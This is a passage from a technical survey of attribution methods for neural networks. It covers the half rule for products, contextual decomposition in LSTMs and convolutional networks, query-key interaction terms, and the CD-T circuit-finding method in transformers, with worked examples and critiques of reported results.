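For this layer taken alone, the half rule also gives the same result as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at many points between a baseline and the input, which takes extra passes. The gradient of a degree-2 function at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times its gradient at $x$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average gradient is half the gradient at $x$.

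Researchers have met the same doubling elsewhere. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proved that passing relevance back through a matrix product gives each factor the full amount, and rescaled the two shares to fit the total. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derived the half rule for the gates of Mamba, a language model architecture without attention. They implement it by rewriting the product as

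$$y = 0.5\,(z_A z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{const}$$

where the bracket marks a quantity that the software treats as a constant. The value of $y$ doesn't change, but its gradient halves. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *RelP*.

*MambaLRP* also compares halving with freezing the gate. The test removes input features in order of relevance and measures how the prediction changes. Halving scored higher than freezing, with 1.978 against 1.577 on movie reviews and 4.715 against 3.592 on images. The researchers didn't test freezing the other factor, because that factor carries information from far back in the sequence. The comparison favours halving for these gates, but it tests the relevance of words and pixels, so it is only indirect evidence about which rule finds better circuits.

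### Where halving is arbitrary

With three factors, the half rule gives different results depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the model computes (2 · 3) · 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product 2 · 3, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If the model computes 2 · (3 · 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24. The Shapley value is 8 for each factor in either order.

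Attention multiplies queries, keys and values, so it has the same structure apart from the softmax. You et al. trained small image classifiers without the softmax, so that the product could be grouped either way, and the two groupings produced different scores. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, avoid the problem by giving a third of a head's credit to each of the query, key and value. Their method, UNPACK, then divides each third among the earlier components that supplied it. The equal split is still a convention, though they report stable results across the alternatives they tried.

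A split can also conserve relevance without being sensible. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) considers layers that multiply a vector $x$ by a number that depends on its length. It analyses a rule that sends half the relevance straight back to each entry of $x$ and divides the other half, which goes through the length, in proportion to each entry's square. Suppose $x = (3, 4)$, and the output's first entry has a relevance of 10 and its second has none. The rule gives 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 to the 3 and 3.2 to the 4, which conserves the total but moves 3.2 to an entry that had no relevance. This happens even if the multiplier is always 1, in which case the layer does nothing and each entry should keep its relevance.

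### Activation functions

An activation function has no cross terms to expand, but the Shapley value still applies. Murdoch and colleagues used it to split tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With two parts, the share of β is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$L(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(\beta) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(\beta+\gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big]\Big)$$

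The other common approach writes the function as its input times a gate and freezes the gate. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, already has this form: $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. RelP freezes $\Phi(z)$ in GELU and $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU. For any other function $g$, the ratio $g(z)/z$ can serve as the gate. Arras and colleagues prove that freezing the gate is equivalent to LRP's identity rule, which passes the relevance of a neuron's output unchanged to its input. The linear step before the neuron then divides that relevance in proportion to β and γ.

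Taking β = 2 and γ = 1, the first factor of the earlier example, tanh(3) is 0.995, and the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(β) to β, the rest to γ | 0.964 | 0.031 | 0.995 |
| Average over orderings | 0.599 | 0.396 | 0.995 |
| Freeze the ratio tanh(3)/3 | 0.663 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| Gradient times input | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Set to zero | 0.233 | 0.031 | 0.264 |

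Gradient times input nearly vanishes for tanh at an input of 3 because the function is almost flat there, although its output is close to its maximum. LRP avoids this problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a basic form of LRP is the usual gradient computation with the derivative of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For SiLU at the same input, gradient times input is too large, at 3.26 for an output of 2.86. *MambaLRP* traces the excess to the term $z^2\sigma'(z)$, which comes from the dependence of the gate $\sigma(z)$ on $z$ and disappears when the gate is frozen.

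Freezing hides the components that shut a neuron off. ReLU, for example, replaces negative inputs with zero. If β = 2 and γ = −3, the neuron's input is −1, so its output and gate are both 0, and freezing gives both parts a score of 0. Averaging over orderings gives β a score of 1 and γ a score of −1, which correctly shows that γ suppressed what β would have produced.

The averaged split, however, relies on tanh(2) and tanh(1), which the model never computed in this run, so it brings back a zero baseline that contribution methods are supposed to avoid. Freezing needs only values from the run. Averaging also requires a lot of computation when there are many parts, because $N$ parts have $N!$ orderings. Murdoch and colleagues never needed more than four parts, or 24 orderings, but the input to a transformer neuron is a sum over dozens or hundreds of earlier components.

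### Biases

Suppose a linear layer turns β into 2 and γ into 1, then adds a bias of 3, so the output is 6. The simplest rule assigns the whole bias to one part. If the bias goes to γ, the scores are 2 for β and 4 for γ, and the score of β equals the effect of removing β.

Hsu and colleagues instead divide the bias in proportion to the size of each part, a rule they take from earlier work by Singh and colleagues:

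$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

The irrelevant part gets the rest. The split is then 4 and 2, which keeps the original ratio of 2 to 1, as intended. But β now gets credit for 2 units of a constant that would be there without it. The ratio also stays the same only if both parts have the same sign. If γ contributes −1 rather than 1, the output is 4, β gets 2 + 2 = 4, and γ gets −1 + 1 = 0, so the score of γ no longer shows that it lowered the output.

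The usual LRP rule for linear layers treats the bias as one more input. If the output of 6 has a relevance of 6, then β gets 2, γ gets 1, and the bias gets 3, which the method doesn't pass back any further. Relevance is therefore only approximately conserved in a model with biases. Arras and colleagues point out that the input tokens' scores add up to the logit exactly only if every bias is zero, and that setting the biases to zero is a useful check on an implementation.

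The question arises again for products and activation functions, because a bias inside them interacts with the other parts. Murdoch and colleagues count the product of a relevant term and a bias as relevant, and the product of two biases as irrelevant. If both 1s in (2 + 1)(3 + 1) were biases, the relevant parts would get 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 instead of 6, and 11 is also the amount that ablation removes. For activation functions, the researchers got better results by always putting the bias first in the ordering. If the input to tanh(3) is the sum of β = 2 and a bias of 1, this reduces β's score from 0.599 to 0.233.

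UNPACK drops biases because constants carry no information about the input. But some components act much like biases. Chen and colleagues traced the inputs to heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then repeated this on matched prompts in which no name occurs twice. In layers 2 to 6, components in the known circuit appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the second set. Components in the first layer scored high on both sets. No rule for bias parameters would identify these first-layer components, and the researchers needed the second set of prompts to find them.

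Proportional division can also become unstable when the parts have opposite signs. If contributions of 101 and −100 add up to 1, and a credit of 10 is divided between them in strict proportion, they receive 1,010 and −1,000. UNPACK limits this by dividing by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 160.8. The scores become 6.3 and −6.2, but they add up to about 0.06 instead of 10, so the added stability comes at the expense of conservation.

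### Reporting interactions as separate terms

Instead of dividing the cross terms, a method can report them. The product (2 + 1)(3 + 1) then has four scores:

| | 3 (relevant) | 1 (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| **2 (relevant)** | 6 | 2 |
| **1 (irrelevant)** | 3 | 1 |

Nothing in this table depends on a convention, and anyone who wants a single number can still apply one of the rules above.

Attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax, suit this treatment because each one is a dot product of a query and a key. If the residual vector at the query position is a sum of parts $u_a$, and the one at the key position is a sum of parts $v_b$, then with normalization frozen the score is

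$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a \sum_b (u_a W_Q)(v_b W_K)^{\top}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use learned features as the parts, along with a bias and an error term for what the features fail to capture. They list the pairs by size to explain why a head attended where it did.

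One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two kinds of query-key feature pairs drive the attention back to "Sue". In the first, features for "Mary" at the query position match features for "the token after Mary" at the key position. In the second, features for "name of an aunt or uncle" match at both positions. Pairs that mix features from the two kinds contribute little. Scoring each feature separately would show that all of them matter, but not that the head relies on two independent matches.

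The researchers tested a similar explanation by intervening on the model. In a prompt about an "Aunt Sally", they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side of the heads involved, which were roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

The expansion works for any way of writing the two vectors as sums, and several studies divide them differently. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits the query and the key each into an average and a token-specific part, which gives four terms. The term that combines the average query with the token-specific part of the key, for example, shows which tokens attract a head's attention from any position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices rather than the activations and scores pairs of their components on each input. *Decomposing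 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates a few directions in the query that encode known features and reports how much of the score they leave unexplained.

The number of pairs is a practical difficulty, since a single attention score has 10,000 terms when 100 features are active at each position. However, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as $\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j s_{ij}$ plus bias terms, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of the two features. The coefficient $s_{ij}$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it in advance. A deeper limitation is that the expansion stops at the softmax. A head attends to a position because that position's score is higher than the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the pairs that kept the other scores low.

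The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues define for patching also applies to activation functions, even though these don't break up into pairs. For two parts of the input, β and γ, with zero as the baseline, the interaction is $f(\beta+\gamma) - f(\beta) - f(\gamma) + f(0)$. For tanh with β = 2 and γ = 1, it is −0.73, because either part alone would produce most of the output.

Studies that summarize an interaction with only two terms still have to divide it between them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how models report concepts that researchers inject into their activations. It splits the resulting change in an attention score into a key term (the change in the key times the new query) and a query term (the old key times the change in the query). Suppose the key goes from 1 to 3 and the query from 1 to 4, so the score rises from 1 to 12. The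 key term is then 2 · 4 = 8 and the query term is 1 · 3 = 3. Multiplying the change in the key by the old query instead would make the key term 2 and the query term 9. The two splits differ by the cross term, 2 · 3 = 6, which the paper's formula assigns to the key.

The study also removed each term from the attention scores and found that removing the key term had the larger effect on the models' reports in every comparison. That result depends partly on the same choice, because removing the key term also removes the cross term. Reporting the cross term separately would show how much of the larger effect comes from the key alone.

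## Contextual decomposition in recurrent and convolutional networks

Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition to explain how long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) combine words. LSTMs, the dominant architecture for language before the transformer, read a sentence one word at a time, updating a memory at each step. Most earlier methods scored each word and added those scores to score a phrase. This sum can't separate what "good" means by itself from how "not" changes it. Contextual decomposition scores the phrase as a unit, so the difference between the phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores measures how the words interact.

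### One step through an LSTM

At step $t$ the network has a cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is its memory, and a hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which it passes to the next step. From the hidden state and the new word's embedding $x_t$ it computes a forget gate $f_t$ and a candidate $g_t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have the same form as $f_t$, with their own weights. All three gates have entries between 0 and 1. The network then updates both states, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry:

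$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

For a chosen phrase, the method splits $h_t$ into $\beta_t + \gamma_t$ and $c_t$ into $\beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$. Every part starts at zero. The method uses the averaged split of activation functions to divide the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate into three parts each. In the forget gate, $f^\beta$ comes from $\beta_{t-1}$ and, if the current word belongs to the phrase, from $x_t$. $f^\gamma$ comes from all other words, and $f^b$ comes from the bias.

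Multiplying out the cell update now gives 15 products, six from the forget gate and nine from the input gate. Five of them count as relevant, because they involve the phrase and no other words:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other ten go to $\gamma^c_t$. The method then splits $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ and multiplies both shares by the whole output gate, because splitting that gate too didn't improve the results. After the last word $T$, the phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, where $W$ is the classifier's weight matrix.

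Take "not good" in "the film is not good", and one entry of the cell state in which positive values mean praise. Suppose that when the network reads "good", the input gate and the candidate split like this:

| | "good" | "not" | Earlier words | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Candidate | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

Suppose also that the old cell state is −0.2, all from "not", and that the forget gate is 0.5, all from its bias. The new cell state is 0.5 · (−0.2) + 0.8 · (−0.3) = −0.34. The phrase "not good" gets −0.1 + (0.6 + 0.2) · (−0.4) = −0.42, and γ gets the remaining 0.08.

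As a phrase on its own, "good" gets (0.5 + 0.2) · 0.5 = 0.35, and "not" gets −0.1 + (0.1 + 0.2) · (−0.9) = −0.37. This assumes that the gates split the same way for each phrase, which is only roughly true. The two scores add up to −0.02, so the interaction is −0.42 − (−0.02) = −0.40. Most of it comes from the product 0.5 · (−0.9), in which "good" opens the input gate and lets the negative candidate from "not" into memory.

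### Tests on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on two collections of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has short film reviews with a sentiment label for every phrase, and Yelp has longer reviews of businesses with only an overall rating. The LSTMs correctly classified 87.2% of the SST reviews and 95.4% of the Yelp reviews.

One test correlated each word's score with its weight in a logistic regression, a simple classifier that ignores word order. Another used SST reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment from the whole review, and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the scores separate positive phrases from negative ones. The baselines included leave-one-out, which sets a word's embedding to zero, and cell decomposition, an earlier method that writes the LSTM's output as a sum over words.

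| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients came close to contextual decomposition on single words in SST, but gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score because the sentiment of the whole review affected their scores. Contextual decomposition also distinguished two kinds of negation. Its interaction scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", while the leave-one-out scores for the two kinds overlapped around zero.

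Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to this kind of test. An LSTM can use word order and context, so its scores needn't match those of a model that can't use them, or human labels for phrases read in isolation. High agreement shows that the scores fit what words usually mean, but it doesn't show how this LSTM used them.

### Images and hierarchies of phrases

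*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks, which classify images by applying small filters across them. A convolution is linear, so it acts on β and γ separately. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the method finds which value is largest in the ordinary run and keeps its β and γ.

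Their first version kept the original rules for biases and activation functions. On deep networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it gave huge scores to regions that should not have mattered. They then divided the biases in proportion to the two parts, and assigned $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ to the relevant part and the remainder to γ. Their evidence for both changes was that the heat maps looked more sensible. The changes made little difference on their smaller networks.

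Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) had independently developed the first version in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* and tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained a network to tell singular from plural Spanish words and put an artificial character in front of some of them. When the character appeared on every singular word and no plural one, it always got the highest score. When it was equally common on both, other characters got the credit instead. Their network had only one layer of filters, so this result doesn't conflict with the failure on ImageNet.

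Singh and colleagues also addressed the problem that a sentence contains too many phrases to inspect. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), first scores single words. It then repeatedly takes the highest-ranked groups, extends each by one neighbouring word, and ranks the extensions by how much the score rises. For "not very good", it joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase before adding "not", which makes the whole negative. On one misclassified review, ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer criticism as negative. The error arose only where the two joined, which suggests that the LSTM had learned a false interaction between them.

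Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class compared ACD with plain contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion (blanking out part of the input). In one task they saw explanations from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. The weaker model was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy on SST from 85.8% to 79.8%. On SST the students did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with plain contextual decomposition. On ImageNet the students did better than guessing only with ACD, and its lead over the other methods was not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15).

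The students also ranked the explanations by how much each one made them trust the model. ACD came first by a significant margin on both SST and ImageNet, with an average rank of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet (higher is better). The sample is small, though, and an explanation can inspire trust without being accurate.

### Changing which interactions count

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) argue that the original five products leave out too much. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject alone determines the verb's form, but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. If those words open a gate, the original rule treats what passes through it as irrelevant.

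Their generalized contextual decomposition lets the researcher choose the products. For tracing a phrase, they add those in which the phrase supplies the content and other words supply the gate, $f^\gamma\odot\beta^c_{t-1}$ and $i^\gamma\odot g^\beta$. The three parts of each gate then add up to the whole gate, and the recurrence simplifies:

$$\beta^c_t = f_t\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g^\beta + i^\beta\odot g^b$$

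(At words inside the phrase they also add $i^b \odot g^b$.) Apart from the bias terms, this amounts to freezing the gates. In the earlier example, "not" now gets −0.82, "good" gets 0.40, and "not good" still gets −0.42. The interaction disappears because "not" gets credit for all the negative content that "good" let in. The change makes it easier to trace a verb's number to its subject, but it would hide the negation that the original rule shows.

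Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They measured how often the model preferred the correct verb form using all information, only the part from the subject, or only the part from the gate biases and the initial state. In a final test, they kept the part from the subject but dropped every product that involves a bias.

| Subject of the sentence | Full model | Subject | Biases | Subject without bias products |
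|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| Plural | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 100% |
| Singular, with a plural noun before the verb | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, with a singular noun before the verb | 92.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model predicts singular verbs by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural. Its bias terms partly encode this default. The default doesn't reflect frequency, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

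Pronouns showed a similar pattern. With only the biases as the source, "he" scored above "she" in every sentence. The full model overcame this default when a sentence mentioned two people who were clearly female, scoring "he" higher only 1.2% of the time, but it scored "he" higher 84.6% of the time when the two people had stereotypically female jobs.

### How much depends on the rules

The size of these effects depends on where the bias is placed in the averaged split. Murdoch and colleagues always put it first, whereas Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orders. For simple singular sentences, without bias products, that change alone raised accuracy from 7.7% to 69.7%. The singular default appeared either way, but the subject seems to carry almost no usable information about a singular verb when the bias comes first, and a fair amount when all orders are averaged.

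*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) compared the original rules with ACD's on the same models. On an LSTM for SST, the correlation with logistic regression weights was 0.62 for the original rules and 0.25 for ACD's. On BERT, an early transformer, ACD's rules did slightly better, with 0.31 against 0.23, so neither set is better in general. Feeding the LSTM each word by itself and reading off the prediction gave a correlation of 0.68.

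They also point out that β depends on context, even though it is supposed to contain only the phrase's own contribution. The averaged split includes the term $\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)$, which changes with the surrounding words, and ACD also uses γ to divide the biases. To address this, they sample other surrounding words from a language model and average over them. One version does this inside contextual decomposition, and another masks the phrase in each sampled sentence. On BERT, the two versions raised the correlation to 0.55 and 0.63. But the comparison favours them, because the logistic regression weights don't depend on context either. Averaging over other sentences also means that the scores no longer describe a single ordinary run of the model.

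Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on arithmetic, where the correct scores are known. They trained single-unit LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence, so each number's correct score is its value, with the sign reversed for the number subtracted. Contextual decomposition was almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, the correlations between its scores and the two numbers averaged −0.26 and −0.50, when they should have been near 1 and −1. LRP with frozen gates reached 0.99 and −0.99. The researchers suspect that contextual decomposition splits the gates inaccurately when their values are close to 0 or 1. Discarding the cross terms may also contribute to the error, since freezing the gates keeps them. The half rule, which beat freezing in Mamba, failed even on addition, so a rule that works well on one architecture may work poorly on another.

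Contextual decomposition did much better on real reviews, where each method was tested by removing the words it scored highest and measuring the drop in accuracy. On a scale where random removal scores 0% and occlusion scores 100%, contextual decomposition scored 92% and LRP with frozen gates scored 97%.

Checking that β and γ add up to the activation would not reveal any of these failures. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, found that the two parts reproduced their model's logits with a relative error below 0.00001, but note that this doesn't test how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions. The scores of separate phrases also need not add up to the output. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, consider this a defect, but Saphra and Lopez use it to measure how strongly two words interact, by how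 much the sum of their separate relevant parts differs from their joint relevant part. In English sentences, this interaction was generally stronger between words closer in the grammatical structure.

### From phrases to components

Nearly all of this work starts with a few words or an image patch as the relevant part. The resulting scores show which inputs mattered but not which parts of the network processed them, so they can't identify a circuit. Jumelet and colleagues came closest by using the gate biases as the source, but they took all the biases together, so their scores don't show where in the network the default is stored. Jin and colleagues applied the method to a transformer but still started from phrases.

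The rules need only a vector split into two parts, which can also be an activation in the middle of the network. Hsu and colleagues use this in CD-T, where the source can be the output of a single attention head.

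## Contextual decomposition in transformers

CD-T follows the output of one attention head through the rest of the model and measures how much of it reaches the logits or some other component. Hsu and colleagues begin by comparing the head's activation on the prompt, $a_x(s)$, with its mean activation over a reference set of prompts, $\mu(s)$:

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

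Everything that other components have added also counts as irrelevant. Mean ablation removes exactly β, so CD-T and mean ablation agree along the direct path to the logits if the final normalization is frozen, apart from any share of a bias assigned to β. They can differ elsewhere because ablation lets later components recompute their outputs.

### Rules for an attention layer

The linear maps that produce a later head's queries, keys and values preserve the split, and CD-T divides their biases in proportion to the size of the two parts. The relevant attention score is the product of the relevant parts alone:

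$$\beta_{score} = \frac{\beta_{key}^{\top}\beta_{query}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \gamma_{score} = \frac{(\beta_{key}+\gamma_{key})^{\top}(\beta_{query}+\gamma_{query})}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \beta_{score}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. All cross terms go to the irrelevant part. CD-T then applies the softmax to the relevant scores by themselves:

$$\beta_{w} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{score}), \qquad \gamma_{w} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{score}+\gamma_{score}) - \beta_{w}$$

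In models like GPT-2, a mask first excludes the positions after the current one. The weights multiply the values in the same way as the keys multiply the queries:

$$\beta_z = \beta_w\,\beta_{value}, \qquad \gamma_z = (\beta_w+\gamma_w)(\beta_{value}+\gamma_{value}) - \beta_z$$

A final linear map returns both parts to the residual stream. For other operations, Hsu and colleagues refer to earlier work on LSTMs and convolutional networks. They do not state a rule for LayerNorm.

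Each γ is whatever remains after subtracting β, so the equations involve no approximation, as the paper says. But they do involve choices, and the choice for the softmax has a strange consequence.

### The softmax of zeros

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and a source writes only at the fourth. A later head at the tenth token gives the fourth token an attention weight of 0.9 and copies its value. The source has written nothing at the tenth position, so the relevant part of the query there is zero, which makes all ten relevant scores zero. Softmax turns these equal scores into a weight of 0.1 for each token. CD-T therefore credits the source with 0.1 of its value instead of 0.9.

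Suppose the value at the fourth token is 3, of which 2 is relevant, and every other value is zero. The head's output is 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, which three rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Relevant | Irrelevant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the attention weights | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| CD-T as printed | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Pure relevant terms only | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

The source would get the same 0.2 if the head gave it an attention weight of 0.01, so the credit doesn't depend on where the head attended. The credit also shrinks as the prompt grows, to 0.01 of the value with 100 visible tokens. Murdoch and colleagues' formula for tanh subtracts the function's value at zero, so that zero relevant input gives zero relevant output, but CD-T's softmax rule has no such term.

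If the source is a head at all positions rather than one, queries and keys both have relevant parts and the scores aren't exactly zero. But the scores still leave out the cross terms, so they are often smaller than the true scores and give more even weights.

The first version of the method avoided the problem by keeping the attention weights fixed and splitting only the values, which gives the source its 0.9. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), who presented this version in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, noted that the weights could be split as well, but found the simpler rule reliable and easier to implement. The later paper doesn't compare the two rules. Its released code may differ from the printed equations, in which case its results come from a different rule.

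### From scores to a circuit

When the target is the model's output, the score is usually the task metric computed from the relevant part, such as the relevant part's logit difference. For a set $T$ of targets inside the model, Hsu and colleagues use

$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\|\beta_t\|_1}{\|\gamma_t\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If β is (3, −1) and γ is (−6, 2), the score is 4/8 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if β were (−3, 1), so the score shows how large a head's contribution is but not whether it helps.

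The search works backward from the output:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For every head upstream of the target, split its activation, carry both parts forward and compute its score.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit.
4. Try removing each head from the circuit, and leave it out if the circuit performs better without it. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than in the previous round. Otherwise, make the newly selected heads the targets and return to step 2.

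Each source needs its own pass through the model, but the whole search takes seconds on GPT-2 small. The CD-T score combines every route from source to target, so a high score may come from a route through several intermediate heads. Path patching, by contrast, can show that one head feeds another directly.

Step 4 brings back intervention because it tests a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The finished circuit therefore depends partly on ablation, although Hsu and colleagues sometimes found this step unnecessary. They also claim that the unsigned score has the advantage of finding heads that lower the right answer's logit. But removing such a head usually improves the circuit's performance, so step 4's pruning rule, as printed, will tend to discard it.

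Propagation through many layers changes the typical size of the scores, so Hsu and colleagues divide each score by the average for the source's layer. A head that scores five times its layer's average then ranks equally high whether the layer is important or unimportant.

The other adjustment guards against numerical instability, which is a particular risk when an entry's two parts have opposite signs. In that case the researchers set one part to zero and the other to the sum, but they don't specify which part becomes zero. Opposite signs can also mean that the source counteracts the rest of the model. If a source contributes −2 to an entry and everything else contributes 5, changing the parts to 0 and 3 erases the source's effect.

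There is no settled rule for how many heads to keep in each round. Hsu and colleagues found no single threshold that works for all tasks, because the distribution of scores varies too much between them.

### Tests against manual circuits

CD-T was tested on IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and on the docstring task in the four-layer model without MLPs. The search used 25 prompts for IOI and 100 for each of the others, and the evaluation used another 100 per task. Agreement with the manual circuit was measured by ROC AUC, the probability that a random head from that circuit ranks above a random head outside it. CD-T averaged 97%. EAP did slightly worse on IOI and greater-than, and ACDC did no better than CD-T on any task.

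ACDC and EAP normally score edges, but in this comparison they scored nodes because CD-T doesn't score edges. Hsu and colleagues left out EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, saying that it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. The circuits consist only of attention heads, and every MLP in GPT-2 was left intact, so the tests don't show whether CD-T can find the MLPs that a task needs.

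The reference circuits are also imperfect. The printed list of 26 heads for IOI includes L11H0 (layer 11, head 0, counting from zero) where it should have L11H10, one of the heads that make the correct name less likely. If the evaluation used the list as printed, it penalized CD-T for finding L11H10.

The reference circuit for the docstring task comes from Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. It has eight heads, and an augmented version adds three. CD-T's circuit contains five of the eight, all three additions, and L0H0, which is in neither version. So a high AUC, which measures the ranking of heads, doesn't mean that the final circuit contains the same heads as the reference.

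The next table compares how well the circuits perform. The metric for greater-than is the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier years. For docstrings, it is the logit of the correct argument minus the highest logit of any other argument in the function.

| | Greater-than, metric | Greater-than, correct | Docstring, metric | Docstring, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
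| Manual heads | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
| Augmented manual heads | | | 3.524 | 66% |
| CD-T heads | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |

On the greater-than task, CD-T keeps eight of the 144 heads (5.5%) and reaches 93% of the full model's metric, compared with 94% for the eight manual heads. These are plain ratios. A proper faithfulness score also needs the metric with all heads ablated, which the paper gives as −2.095. That can't be right, because the metric is a difference between two probabilities and can't fall below −1. The same number appears in the docstring results, where such a value is possible.

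If −2.095 is correct for docstrings, CD-T's faithfulness on that task is (3.235 + 2.095) / (3.661 + 2.095) = 0.93. But the circuit answers only 57% of the prompts correctly, while the full model answers all of them correctly. These failures are not visible in the average margin because large margins on some prompts offset wrong answers on others. The circuit is also not very selective, since it includes 31.3% of the model's heads according to the paper.

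Hsu and colleagues also added heads in order of score and measured faithfulness as the circuit grew. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than EAP on all three tasks. This score means only that the circuit matches the model on the average metric, although Hsu and colleagues describe it as perfectly replicating the model's behaviour. The manual circuits did better than circuits of the same size from either method, so neither method had found the best heads.

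Another test compared the faithfulness of CD-T's circuits with that of random circuits. For IOI, the best circuit used 0.4% of the nodes, counting each head at each position separately. It was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of all nodes. The greater-than circuit did equally well, and the docstring circuit met the same standard against random circuits containing up to 80% of the model. The phrase "80% more faithful" in the abstract refers to the share of random circuits that were less faithful than CD-T's, not to how much more faithful CD-T's were.

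Even large random circuits are a weak standard. If a task depended on eight particular heads, a random 60% of the heads would include all eight in less than 2% of draws ($0.6^8 \approx 0.017$). The test makes it unlikely that CD-T's circuits are faithful by luck, but a circuit with several wrong heads could also pass.

### The IOI circuit head by head

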